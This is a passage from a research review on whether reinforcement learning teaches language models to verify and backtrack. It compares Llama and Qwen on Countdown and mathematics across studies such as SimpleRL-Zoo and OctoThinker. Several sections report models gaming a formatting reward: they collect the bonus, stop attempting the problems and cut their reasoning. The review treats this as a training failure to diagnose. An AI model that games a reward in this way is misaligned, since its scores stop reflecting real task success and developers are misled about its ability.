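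Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B often fell into this trap. Park and colleagues fixed this by sampling more rollouts per puzzle early in training, which made a correct rollout more likely. Llama-3.1-8B escaped without the extra rollouts. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B did not escape with the usual four rollouts per puzzle, and with more rollouts each escaped in only two of three runs. As in Mei and colleagues' example, training first moves towards a common second-best option.

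Gandhi and colleagues also gave a formatting bonus of 0.1, so their Llama may have had the same incentive to collect the bonus without solving the puzzles. It can't have done only that, since it solved about 30% of them. But outcomes vary so much between runs that comparisons based on single runs need caution.

Even after escaping, the Llama models did not learn to reason properly. They usually guessed one expression, then padded the response with repetitions or gibberish. The untrained Qwen models tended to guess one expression after another until they ran out of space.

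The number of guesses alone could make a large difference. Park and colleagues count at most 108 different expressions for a puzzle with three numbers, and estimate that a model making ten random guesses has about a 10% chance of success. If only one expression is right, a single guess would succeed about 1% of the time. A model that makes ten guesses therefore gives reinforcement learning about ten times as many successes to reward, provided that it submits the guess that reaches the target. The two families may differ at the start less in their capacity for reflection than in their tendency to keep guessing.

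Park and colleagues suspected that Llama needed more practice with the answer format. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B for 50 updates, using at most 12,800 examples, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. This time, Llama learned the different kinds of puzzle in much the same order as Qwen.

This result doesn't establish that Llama lacked formatting and not reflection, because the examples taught more than formatting. Each showed two to four failed attempts before the right one. For the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 and the target 24, an example includes "3 + 8 + 8 - 3 = 16 (Incorrect)" and ends with "8/(3 - 8/3) = 24 (Correct)". Marking an attempt as incorrect and then trying another is a simple form of verification and retrying, so the result fits the explanation of Gandhi and colleagues equally well. Gandhi and colleagues' examples with empty reasoning also count against the formatting explanation,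 since they presumably taught Llama the answer format too, and its score hardly changed.

The bare examples narrow down what Llama was missing. A program chose the failed attempts at random, so the examples contained no skilled search, first-person reasoning or "wait". Llama may only have needed to learn that a response can contain a failed attempt, a label and another attempt.

### Whether the behaviours are necessary

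Gandhi and colleagues claim that the behaviours help cause improvement and that a model needs them to make good use of longer responses. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) repeats the causal claim and adds that models without the behaviours "struggle to benefit from identical training".

The priming experiments support the causal claim for Llama on Countdown. Adding examples of the behaviours was enough to produce a large improvement, even if the examples also taught other things. Showing that the behaviours are necessary is harder, because it requires ruling out every other way of getting the improvement. The controls ruled out two, neither of which involved any reasoning. A more direct test would be to remove the reflective behaviours from Qwen, leave the rest of its reasoning intact, and see whether it still improves.

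Later experiments show that Llama can learn a good deal of Countdown without reflective priming. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning, searching for the best settings for each run. They also tried evolution strategies, a method that scores many copies of a model with random noise added to their parameters, then shifts the original parameters towards the noise in the copies that scored well. The table gives Countdown accuracy in percent. GRPO used groups of 30 rollouts.

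| Instruction-tuned model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Among the smaller models, Llama started lower than Qwen but finished higher under both reinforcement learning algorithms. So Qwen's advantage in the original comparison depends on the model version and training settings. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports a similar rise for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from 1.8% to 37.8% with GRPO.

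These results are weaker evidence against the necessity claim than they first appear. Instruction tuning may have taught Llama to check its work, and Qiu and colleagues did not count reflective behaviours in its Countdown responses. The PPO and GRPO scores are also close to the 30% to 35% that the base Llama reached without reflective priming, though the puzzle sets differ, so the scores are not exactly comparable. The 51.6% from evolution strategies is stronger evidence against the claim because it came without any reflective examples. But that figure may depend on the setup, since *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* reports only 37.4% for the same model after 100 rounds of evolution strategies.

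A worked example in the prompt may also be enough to bring out the behaviours. In an undated blog post, Shreyas Sharma describes training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Countdown with GRPO for 256 steps without any growth in its reasoning. Adding one well-chosen example to the prompt during training could double the reward and change which behaviours the model used. This is a weaker intervention than priming because the model doesn't first train on the example.

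Kim and colleagues changed the behaviours directly in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning traces. They found a direction in the model's activations associated with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", and steered the model along it while it solved 1,024 Countdown puzzles. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four behaviours became more common. Steering in the opposite direction removed about 2.3 verifications and 1.1 backtracks per response on average, but accuracy fell only to 23.8%.

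More reflection thus accompanied a much higher score, but reducing reflection lowered this model's score only slightly. In a statistical breakdown, the four behaviours accounted for only about a fifth of the gain. That estimate depends on causal assumptions, and steering a trained model differs from removing a behaviour before reinforcement learning. Still, the estimate suggests that counts of the four behaviours miss much of what makes a response successful.

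### Why Countdown favours reflection

A model playing Countdown can check its answer by comparing the result with the target, so it will rarely miss a failure or reject a correct answer. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the model notices every failure, a second attempt adds 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75 percentage points, nearly doubling its success rate. Algebra problems usually don't state a target, so a model can't check its answers this way.

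The usual way of making Countdown puzzles also favours simple search. Park and colleagues examined 10,000 puzzles from TinyZero, the public project whose method Gandhi and colleagues followed. Of the 114 possible solution patterns with three or four numbers, 18 never occurred, and addition and subtraction were much more common than multiplication and division. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on such puzzles, it did not reliably learn most of the four-number patterns. Qwen's 60% and primed Llama's similar score may therefore come mostly from easy addition and subtraction puzzles.

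Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, backtracking helped on Sudoku but not on ordinary Countdown. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) treats the amount of backtracking in the examples as a setting to tune, without assuming that more is better. Priming can also help beyond puzzles, at least when the examples are dialogues. Kim and colleagues found that models primed with dialogues learned to tell true political headlines from false ones faster than unprimed models did, even though the dialogues did not include that task.

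Both models in the main comparison have about 3 billion parameters, and other base models may depend less on added reflective examples. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports significant gains for every base model in its experiments after zero-RL on only 8,000 mathematics problems.

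## How much reflective data is needed, and of what kind

Gandhi and colleagues changed how Llama learned Countdown with a thousand worked examples, but they did not vary how much backtracking each example contained. Cai, Wang and colleagues did so in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, first released in May 2025, and found that examples can contain too much backtracking as well as too little. Later studies used billions of tokens, which is closer to the scale of real model training. But in most of them the reflective text came with a lot of extra mathematics, so the effect of the reflection alone is hard to measure.

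### The number of backtracks

Cai and colleagues fine-tuned models on synthetic solutions to three kinds of puzzle, then trained them with PPO. The Countdown puzzles had four to six numbers, and the Sudoku boards had 30 to 60 empty cells. In ARC-1D, the model is given a few rows of coloured cells before and after a change, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new row. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2, so they may already have learned to do some checking.

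For Countdown and Sudoku, the researchers used a search program to find a solution, then added a fixed number of wrong branches, each followed by a return to the last valid step. In one Countdown example with a target of 124, the solution reaches 20 × 10 = 200 and subtracts 47 to get 153. After the sentence "Wait, this doesn't lead to the correct solution," it goes back to 200 and subtracts 76. In ARC-1D, a wrong branch applies a rule that doesn't fit. The table gives accuracy in percent after reinforcement learning.

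| Puzzle | Backtracks per example | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-1D | 0 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 91.5 |
| ARC-1D | 1 | 86.9 | 92.1 | 85.3 |
| ARC-1D | 2 | 86.1 | 89.3 | 87.2 |
| ARC-1D | 3 | 84.8 | 91.4 | 82.6 |
| Countdown | 0 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 37.6 |
| Countdown | 1 | 69.7 | 59.4 | 63.0 |
| Countdown | 2 | 60.8 | 57.7 | 48.2 |
| Countdown | 3 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 44.4 |
| Sudoku | 0 | 14.4 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
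| Sudoku | 1 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 23.4 |
| Sudoku | 5 | 28.9 | 32.1 | 25.2 |
| Sudoku | 10 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 26.9 |

One backtrack was best for Countdown in all three models, and five or ten were best for Sudoku. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder puzzles need more backtracking. The Countdown result also held for a newer model, Qwen3.5-2B, which scored 47.6% with one backtrack, 35.2% with none and 32.1% with two. But three puzzles are weak support for a general rule, and they differ in more than difficulty. The Sudoku results are also erratic. Qwen2.5-3B solved 28.9% of the boards with five backtracks but none with one or ten. The zeros look more like collapsed training runs than an effect of the number of backtracks.

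Reinforcement learning without any examples took Qwen2.5-3B from 0.4% to 47.9% on Countdown. The same model did worse after examples with no backtracks or with three, so the wrong examples can be worse than none. On ARC-1D, reinforcement learning alone reached only 23.4%, against 90.1% after examples without backtracking. Most of the benefit of examples on that task must have come from showing the model how to solve the puzzle.

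On Sudoku, reinforcement learning alone stalled at a reward of 0.1, the bonus for correct formatting, and the model solved no puzzles. Adding examples without backtracks raised the share of puzzles solved to 14.4%, and examples with five backtracks raised it to 28.9%, so about half of the gain did not require backtracking in the examples.

Backtracking also makes responses longer. For Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, the paper lists an average of 109 output tokens with no backtracks and 796 with one, so the model had far more room to calculate. But length can't explain why further backtracks hurt, because responses with two and three backtracks averaged a similar 883 and 745 tokens. In the iGSM experiments, by contrast, accuracy kept rising with the retry rate. A false start there ended before the model had calculated anything, whereas a wrong branch in Countdown contains finished arithmetic that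 doesn't reach the target.

### Whether the examples have to be right

Cai and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning on each of eight tasks and collected its right and wrong solutions. They fine-tuned copies of the original model on either the right solutions or the wrong ones, then repeated the reinforcement learning. On all but one task, wrong solutions helped or hurt in much the same way as right ones. In the same comparison with Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, the two versions finished at 37.5% and 40.5%. This agrees with the earlier finding that Llama learned as well from wrong Countdown solutions as from right ones. However, most of the Qwen solutions went straight to an answer, so the test doesn't show whether corrections have to be right.

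The reasoning in the training examples still has to match the question. Cai and colleagues took their best backtracking examples and paired each question with the solution to a different one. Reinforcement learning then produced almost no improvement. In one response, a model trained this way works out 951 − 48 as 885, writes that this "doesn't lead to the correct solution", tries another branch, gets 933 and declares success. It then submits an expression that doesn't match its working. The model had learned the wording of backtracking without learning to compare a result with the target, and PPO did not correct this.

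In a small test on ordinary mathematics, one backtrack was also better than none. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 25.7% on the MATH dataset when its training examples contained one backtrack and 20.8% when they contained none. The examples without backtracks were the dataset's own solutions, while a much stronger Qwen model rewrote the others to include a mistake and a recovery, so some of the gain may come from the stronger model's explanations.

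### OctoThinker and the mathematics that Llama lacked

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*OctoThinker*, 2025) studied what Llama needs before reinforcement learning on general mathematics. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on about 8,000 problems. Qwen's correct responses grew steadily longer and its accuracy rose. Llama's responses quickly reached the 4,096-token limit but contained hardly any reasoning. Llama typically gave a boxed answer at once, then repeated itself. Its accuracy barely improved, and on GSM8K it fell.

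The researchers then trained Llama on another 20 billion tokens before reinforcement learning and varied the text. FineMath-4plus, a collection of mathematical web pages, helped only slightly, and Llama still fell into repetition. Another collection, MegaMath-Web-Pro, helped much more. Liu and colleagues had more success with FineMath than these researchers did, but they followed it with question-and-answer text.

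Reflection probably does not explain this difference. A language model had rewritten the pages in MegaMath-Web-Pro, under instructions to remove noise and make the text concise and logically structured. This rewriting probably removed false starts. The text that helped Llama most may therefore have contained less self-correction than the original web pages, although Wang and colleagues did not count it.

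Wang and colleagues next replaced a tenth of the web text with questions and answers. Short worked solutions did not improve results after reinforcement learning, but long reasoning traces, which can include reflection and backtracking, improved them greatly. The comparison favours the traces in two ways. Models trained on them could write up to 8,192 tokens during reinforcement learning, twice the limit for the others. The traces were also solutions to competition-style problems like those in the tests, while the short solutions came from less carefully selected web documents. In a later trial, the source of the questions made a substantial difference by itself.

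Long traces also made reinforcement learning unstable. Response lengths suddenly jumped and accuracy dropped. Adding 1% of instruction-following data improved accuracy for a while but did not prevent the collapse, and a more detailed prompt only delayed it. Gradually raising the length limit worked better. The researchers allowed 2,048 tokens for the first 200 steps, 4,096 until step 320 and 8,192 until step 400. Length then grew steadily and accuracy kept improving.

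### What the long traces added

The final OctoThinker recipe has two stages. In the first, Llama trained on 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate. Rewritten mathematical web pages made up 72.5% of this text, and the rest was general web text, code and a few questions and answers. In the second, it trained on 20 billion more tokens while the learning rate fell. Wang and colleagues made three versions of this stage, which shared 70% of their data and differed in the rest:

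| Version | Long traces (%) | Short solutions (%) | MATH-500 before reinforcement learning, 3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 30 | 0 | 25.8 |
| Hybrid | 10 | 20 | 30.8 |
| Short | 0 | 30 | 31.4 |

The original Llama-3.2-3B scored 7.4% on this test, and the first stage alone had raised it to 22.4%.

After reinforcement learning, the long version at 3 billion parameters performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B. The short and hybrid versions were only marginally behind, mainly on the harder benchmarks. At 1 billion parameters, the long version was slightly worse than the others. Llama came close to Qwen even without long traces, which suggests that on these problems it had mostly lacked training in mathematics and practice in answering questions.

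This is the best available estimate of what reflective text contributes on ordinary mathematics, but it is rough. The versions differ in their problems and solution lengths, and the paper has no counts of self-correction before or after reinforcement learning. The long version also trained on only about 6 billion tokens of traces, or 2.7% of the 220 billion in the whole recipe.

Gains from extra text may not be visible until after reinforcement learning. In a separate run on mathematical web pages, models saved after 70 billion and 100 billion tokens had similar scores before reinforcement learning, but the second did better after it. At 3 billion parameters, models trained on the long traces did worse than those trained on short solutions before reinforcement learning and better after it, so a developer who tested only the base models would have rejected the long traces.

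Developers of open models now routinely include such data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a mid-training mixture with synthetic reasoning for seven skills, including one called backtracking. One backtracking task is to work from an answer back to the original problem, rather than to give up a line of reasoning. When the developers removed all reasoning traces and instruction data from a 100-billion-token mixture and kept its size the same, every base-model score was lower. They did not remove reflective text separately, so the result is evidence only for the combined effect of the reasoning traces and instruction data.

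### Thoughts added to ordinary text

Another approach keeps the web pages and adds reasoning to them. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) had a large model, gpt-oss-120b, insert "thoughts" at suitable points in general and mathematical web text. Llama-3-8B learned to predict both the text and the thoughts. In some runs, the researchers then applied reinforcement learning to the web text itself. Given the start of a passage, the model wrote a thought and a continuation, and earned a reward if gpt-oss-120b judged the continuation close enough to the original. For the last column of the table, the researchers then trained all versions with ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The scores are averages over five benchmarks.

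| Mid-training | Tokens (billions) | Before final training (%) | After final training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.8 | 12.0 |
| Original text | 10.5 | 10.0 | 16.5 |
| Text with thoughts | 10.5 | 22.2 | 34.8 |
| Text with thoughts, then reinforcement learning on the text | 11 | 33.9 | 38.4 |

Training on text with thoughts worked far better than training on the same number of tokens of the original text, so the gain didn't come from training for longer. But these thoughts are mostly explanations that fill gaps in the reasoning. Published text contains few mistakes for the annotating model to correct, and Tan and colleagues did not measure how many thoughts revised something. The thoughts also contain knowledge from a much larger model.

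The benefit looks larger than it is because the starting scores were low. Llama-3-8B solved only 1.2% of GSM8K questions in this study, but Wang and colleagues measured 55.1% for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B with eight worked examples in the prompt. Much of the early gain may come from learning how to respond to a question given without examples.

Qwen3-8B could already do this, and its average over the five benchmarks fell from 59.0% to 47.4% after mid-training on the original text and to 42.9% after mid-training on the text with thoughts. Reinforcement learning on web text brought it back to 59.5%. (The averages printed in the paper are lower but follow the same pattern.) A model that has already trained on a lot of reasoning may gain little from more.

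*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) tests a similar method over a wider range of data amounts. Llama-3.2-3B kept improving as it trained on up to 100 billion tokens of text with generated thoughts. On AIME 2024, it scored about 15 percentage points higher than a model that went straight to fine-tuning, which solved almost nothing. Because that baseline had no mid-training, the improvement combines the effects of the thoughts and the extra text. The final stage was fine-tuning on reasoning traces, not reinforcement learning.

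### Text chosen from a model's failures

Wang and Chen used far less text when they further pretrained on passages containing phrases from failed rollouts. For comparison, they also trained on an equal amount of text retrieved with neutral phrases such as "step 1".

With 35 million tokens inserted before mid-training, OLMo2-1B finished at 38.2% on GSM8K. It scored 36.2% with the neutral text and 37.4% with neither. These are averages over three runs, and results varied by about one point between runs, so the gain over no extra text is within the noise. After mid-training, the three scores were 60.6%, 60.0% and 59.3%. Larger doses did not help:

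| Retrieved text (tokens) | OLMo2-1B on GSM8K, after reinforcement learning (%) | Qwen3-4B on eight benchmarks, before reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.4 | 37.5 |
| 35 million | 38.2 | 40.5 |
| 100 million | 37.7 | 35.2 |
| 1 billion | 33.4 | 18.8 |

The OLMo2 phrases were mostly reflective, such as "Let's recheck", while the Qwen3-4B phrases named mathematical and scientific operations. The operations were much easier to teach. The accuracy of Qwen3-4B's rollouts containing "the inverse of A" rose from 0% to 49.9%, while the accuracy of OLMo2's rollouts containing reflective phrases barely improved.

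Wang and Chen's explanation is that inverting a matrix has a definite correct procedure, which a passage can show in full. A passage in which someone rechecks a calculation shows how they found one mistake, but the next mistake will be different. If they are right, adding examples of reflection will often teach a model to reflect more without teaching it to correct more of its mistakes. The corpus may also have been too small or too mixed to teach correction, since a passage with an exact match for "Let's recheck" may not contain a successful correction.

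### Reasoning data from the start of pretraining

Most of these experiments add data to a finished model, but Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, trained models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on a trillion tokens each. One model was trained without dedicated reasoning data. For the others, such data made up 20% of the text and came from a large, varied collection of questions and answers, 1.2 million long reasoning traces by strong models, or both. The middle and right columns below use different benchmarks, and all models were fine-tuned on the same long traces.

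| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| Long traces | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Varied collection | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

Akter and colleagues then applied GRPO to the two extremes. The model with both kinds of data averaged 56.7%, and the model with neither averaged 37.9%. On AIME 2024, they scored 45.2% and 12.3%. With twice the fine-tuning data, the model without reasoning data scored 34.0%, still below the weakest of the others.

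This is strong evidence that early training data has lasting effects, but not that reflection causes them. The varied collection, which helped most, is 56% mathematics and ranges from simple questions to long dialogues. The long traces probably contain much more reflection, since they appear to be the OpenThoughts3 collection, in which Tsui found many revision markers. Used alone, the traces raised the score after pretraining by only 2.3 points.

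Repetition may have limited the benefit of the long traces. To fill 200 billion tokens without repeats, 1.2 million traces would need to average about 167,000 tokens each, so the model must have seen them many times. Adding them to the varied collection produced no gain after pretraining but a gain of 4.3 points after fine-tuning, which Akter and colleagues call a latent benefit. But the fine-tuning used the same traces, so the model may simply have benefited from seeing them again.

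Fine-tuning on longer answers clearly improved reasoning. The model pretrained on the varied collection scored 32.8% after fine-tuning on that collection and 42.7% after fine-tuning on only its answers of more than 4,096 tokens. However, its instruction-following score fell from 57.6% to 39.9%. Long answers tend to contain more reflection, but also more of every other kind of reasoning.

### Better first answers

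If reflective text raises accuracy, it may do so mainly by improving models' first answers rather than by teaching them to correct themselves. *First Try Matters* (2025) tests this by varying the amount of reflection in fine-tuning data and recording each candidate answer within a response. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) reviews the results and reports that models trained on the most reflection beat those trained on the least by 4.05 percentage points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this and later reflection for only 0.3.

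The researchers also varied the share of reflections that changed a wrong answer into a right one, from none to all. This made no meaningful difference to how often the models made such corrections. At 100%, the rate was 5.3% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 3.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In comparisons of other models before and after reinforcement learning, most of the improvement was also in the first answer.

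*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* offers the explanation that fine-tuning teaches a model to write reflective text but not when it is needed, because training rewards imitation of the whole trace and gives no separate signal for the decision to try again. The iGSM and protein models also improved by more than their corrections could explain.

However, this way of counting misses some self-correction. If a model fixes a mistake in its working before it reaches any answer, the fix counts as an improvement in the first answer. The 0.3 points are therefore a lower limit on what self-correction contributed.

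### Choosing a dose, and the missing comparison

For a puzzle with a checkable answer, a developer could start with one backtrack per example and add more only if the task needs a deep search. Reinforcement learning without any examples is also worth trying, since it beat two of the four backtrack counts tested on Countdown. Each correction should respond to the problem in its example, but whether the final answer is correct seems to matter less. For mathematics, good mathematical text and ordinary worked solutions should come first. Long traces can then make up a small part of the mixture, with a length limit that rises during reinforcement learning. The habit of self-correction may still not last, because reinforcement learning can erase markers that fine-tuning has added.

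Developers can also create reflective data without a stronger model. In *SkillFactory* (2025), a model attempts each problem several times and critiques its own attempts. A program keeps only the critiques that judge the attempt correctly, then joins attempts and critiques into traces that end in a correct answer. The mistakes in these traces are the model's own, unlike the planted errors in most synthetic data.

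No study has yet compared the same corpus with and without its reflective passages at the scale of pretraining. The OctoThinker versions used different problems, Tan and colleagues did not separate reflective thoughts from explanations, and Akter and colleagues' baseline lacked all of the added reasoning data. A better test would take one large set of reasoning traces and make a second version that replaces the abandoned attempts and corrections with plain explanations of the same mathematics, equal in length. Researchers would train one model from scratch on each version, then count successful self-corrections before and after applying the same reinforcement learning to both.

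If only the model trained on the reflective version learned to correct itself, that would favour the imitation account, but if the other model eventually learned to as well, that would favour discovery. Cost is a serious obstacle, since Akter and colleagues used 512 GPUs for pretraining at this scale. The editing would also be difficult, because a trace's final solution often uses something from an abandoned attempt.

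## Reinforcement learning from base models that show little reflection

Without two matched corpora to train on, the next best test of the discovery account is to apply reinforcement learning to existing base models that hardly reflect and see whether that changes. *SimpleRL-Zoo*, from March 2025, is the broadest attempt and covers zero-RL on ten base models. Mistral-Small-24B showed almost no verification or backtracking before training, but used them in about half of its responses afterward. This is the strongest evidence so far that reinforcement learning can bring out reflection in a model that shows almost none, though its strength depends on what counted as reflection and what the model was writing before training.

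### Ten base models and one recipe

The researchers sorted problems from GSM8K and the MATH dataset into easy, medium and hard sets of about 8,000 each, and chose a set for each model based on its ability. For example, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the easy set and the larger Qwen models on the hard one. Each model generated eight rollouts of up to 8,192 tokens per problem and was trained with GRPO, without the division by length that Liu and colleagues criticise. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no bonus for formatting.

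GPT-4o labelled which of the models' solutions to OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, contained verification, backtracking, subgoal setting or enumeration (working through cases one by one). The table covers the eight models whose behaviour the paper describes individually. Accuracy is the average over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Change in behaviours |
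|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 | 49.6 | Verification and backtracking from nearly 0% to about 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 22.0 | Verification and enumeration up three- to fourfold |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 | 29.2 | Verification and enumeration up three- to fourfold |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 5.3 | 18.6 | No noticeable growth |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1 | 20.9 | Mostly subgoal setting, up four- to fivefold |
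| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.5 | 36.1 | Mostly subgoal setting, up four- to fivefold |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 | 55.2 | Little change from a high starting level |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 | 61.9 | Little change from a high starting level |

In the Countdown comparison, the smaller Llama-3.2-3B showed little verification or backtracking even after training. The Llama result here indicates that a Llama base model can learn to verify more without priming, at least at 8 billion parameters and on easy mathematics. The larger Qwen models gained about 15 points, but their reflective behaviours barely changed.

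The paper is not quite consistent about where Mistral-Small-24B started. It puts the starting point at "nearly 0%" but also lists the model among those whose verification rose three- to fourfold, and a fourfold rise to 50% would start at about 12%. The "nearly 0%" figure may be right for backtracking but too low for verification.

The researchers argue that training did more than make the base model's existing solutions more frequent. They gave the base and trained versions of Mistral-Small-24B up to 128 attempts at each problem from two competitions and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead however many attempts they allowed. If training had only promoted solutions that the base model already found once in thirty or forty attempts, the gap should have nearly closed by 128. But training can also build on solutions that the base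 model finds once in ten thousand attempts, and those would leave the gap open.

### What the judge counted as verification

In DeepSeek-Math-7B, the two measures of reflection gave different results. The share of responses with words such as "wait", "recheck" and "try again" stayed low throughout training, while GPT-4o's labels showed a clear rise in reflection. The researchers conclude that keyword counts miss reflection that doesn't use these words.

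Some of the passages that GPT-4o labelled are clearly reflective. In one problem, the model must find numbers a and b such that f(x) − f(a) = (x − a)²(x − b), where f(x) = x³ + 3x² + 1. The untrained Mistral-Small-24B gives a wrong answer after one line of faulty algebra. The trained model tries b = 0, finds that a must then be −3/2, substitutes both into a second equation and gets 9/4 instead of the required 0. It then writes "Let's try another possibility" and reaches the right answer, a = −2 and b = 1. This is real verification and backtracking, although a keyword count would also have identified the passage because it contains "however", which is on the keyword list.

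Other examples are much weaker. When asked for the angle between two lines, the trained DeepSeek-Math-7B computes a dot product, two lengths and a cosine, once each, and answers 90 degrees. The paper describes this as implicit verification, but the model never returns to an earlier result. In another example, the model writes "Let's check" before testing whether the next number in a sequence is prime, but this test is just the next step of the solution. The judge, GPT-4o, was told to "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors", which may have encouraged such labels. The researchers reviewed some labels by hand but give no error rate.

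Even real reflection in these samples doesn't always correct anything. In a problem about averages, DeepSeek-Math-7B correctly finds that a = 27. It then checks this against the wrong set of numbers, gets 23 where the problem requires 42, and writes "Let's try again". On the second try it averages 24 and 30, which gives 27, and takes this as confirmation. In the earlier formula this is a false alarm, though the model kept its correct answer. GPT-4o labelled the passage as backtracking.

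The 50% figure for Mistral-Small-24B is therefore probably too high as a measure of reflection, and the paper does not report how often the model replaced a wrong step with a right one.

### What the base models wrote before training

Some of the untrained models' responses barely contained a solution, which left little or nothing to check. One printed example from Mistral-Small-24B contains only the words "Step-by-step solution:" and a bit of chat formatting. DeepSeek-Math-7B's response to the question about the two lines was a request for clarification.

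This could inflate the increase. Suppose a base model writes a proper solution in 20% of its responses and checks its work in 10% of those solutions. The measured rate of checking is then 2%. If all training does is make every response a proper solution, the rate rises to 10%, even though the model checks the same share of its proper solutions as before.

This can hardly be the whole explanation for Mistral-Small-24B. For its reflection rate to rise from nearly 0% to 50% this way, the model must already have been checking its work in about half of its proper solutions before training. It solved 11.6% of the OlympiadBench problems at that stage and must have made a serious attempt at many others, so that much checking would have been visible from the start. A fairer comparison would count reflection only in responses that attempt the problem, both before and after training.

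### The model that improved without reflecting

Reinforcement learning raised Mistral-7B-v0.1's score on GSM8K from 21.2% to 75.0%, but reflection stayed rare. The imitation account predicts this for a model that has never learned to correct itself.

Other reasons are possible. Many of this model's responses ran into the length limit, and the researchers who read them found incoherent text in a mixture of languages, so something was wrong with the training. The model was also weak, and weak models often gain nothing from rechecking. It could improve a great deal on its easy training problems just by making fewer slips. Checking should help more on harder problems, but when the researchers tried the hard set, the model earned too few rewards to learn from, and its responses grew longer without becoming more accurate. There may have been no set of problems easy enough for this model to learn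 from but hard enough for reflection to help.

### Short solutions before reinforcement learning

One experiment in *SimpleRL-Zoo* varies only the training a model receives before reinforcement learning. It fine-tunes Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short, good solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. The fine-tuned model began reinforcement learning with much higher accuracy than the base model, but the base model overtook it. When the model had been fine-tuned for 100 steps, its rates of verification, backtracking and enumeration all peaked lower than the base model's. With 500 steps, verification and enumeration declined late in training.

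Fine-tuning on general instructions had a similar effect on accuracy. The table shows the best average that Mistral-Small-24B reached in 100 iterations of reinforcement learning after different amounts of this fine-tuning.

| Steps of fine-tuning | Best average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 49.6 |
| 10 | 48.2 |
| 20 | 44.6 |
| 200 | 38.9 |
| 4,000 | 34.0 |

Twenty steps cover only about 10,000 examples, so even brief fine-tuning on polished answers can do lasting harm. *Self-Correction Bench* left open whether chat models never had the habit of correcting themselves or lost it in fine-tuning. In Mistral-Small-24B, fine-tuning suppressed the habit, or at least the model's ability to acquire it.

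The result also fits the priming experiments on Llama, where examples with reflection helped much more than monologues without deliberate backtracking. A few thousand examples seem to determine which kinds of response a model tries during reinforcement learning, and the model then has trouble finding others. This supports the claim that the text a model trains on matters, although the text here came after pretraining.

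### Rewards for formatting

When a Llama model fails to develop reflection, the cause may be the reward. *SimpleRL-Zoo* tested a rule that deducted a point whenever the final answer was not in the required box. Llama-3.1-8B, which often omitted the box, collapsed under this rule, with its responses growing quickly while its accuracy stayed flat. Even Qwen2.5-7B, which already used the box, ended with lower accuracy and shorter reasoning than it did without the rule.

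GRPO makes this problem worse for weak models. If all eight rollouts for a problem are wrong, their rewards differ only because of formatting, so the update rewards only formatting. A model that rarely solves anything can mostly learn where to put the answer, and it may do so by cutting out the reasoning in which reflection could have appeared.

*Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* describes a more extreme case, in which formatting earned half of the total reward. The researchers trained models with different instructions at the top of every problem. When the instruction was to write a plan first, both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B learned to produce correctly formatted responses and stopped trying to solve the problems, so the failure is not limited to Llama. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 49.4% to 0% on MATH-500.

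With the usual instruction to think first, Llama-3.1-8B finished this training at 9.6% on MATH-500, compared with 23.0% in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. The two runs also used different problems and different amounts of training, so formatting is only one possible explanation for the gap. The lower score should not be attributed to Llama's pretraining.

Small models had a similar problem on Countdown, and ablations by Park and colleagues suggest how a model can come to write long responses without reasoning. Early in training, when a response earns either nothing or the formatting bonus of 0.1, GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which can make an update up to 20 times larger. Large negative updates lower the probability of every token in the response, including the one that ends it, so the model keeps writing after it has given its answer. The longer responses would then be a side effect of the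 algorithm. Liu and colleagues made a similar argument about a different term in GRPO.

### Asking for a behaviour during training

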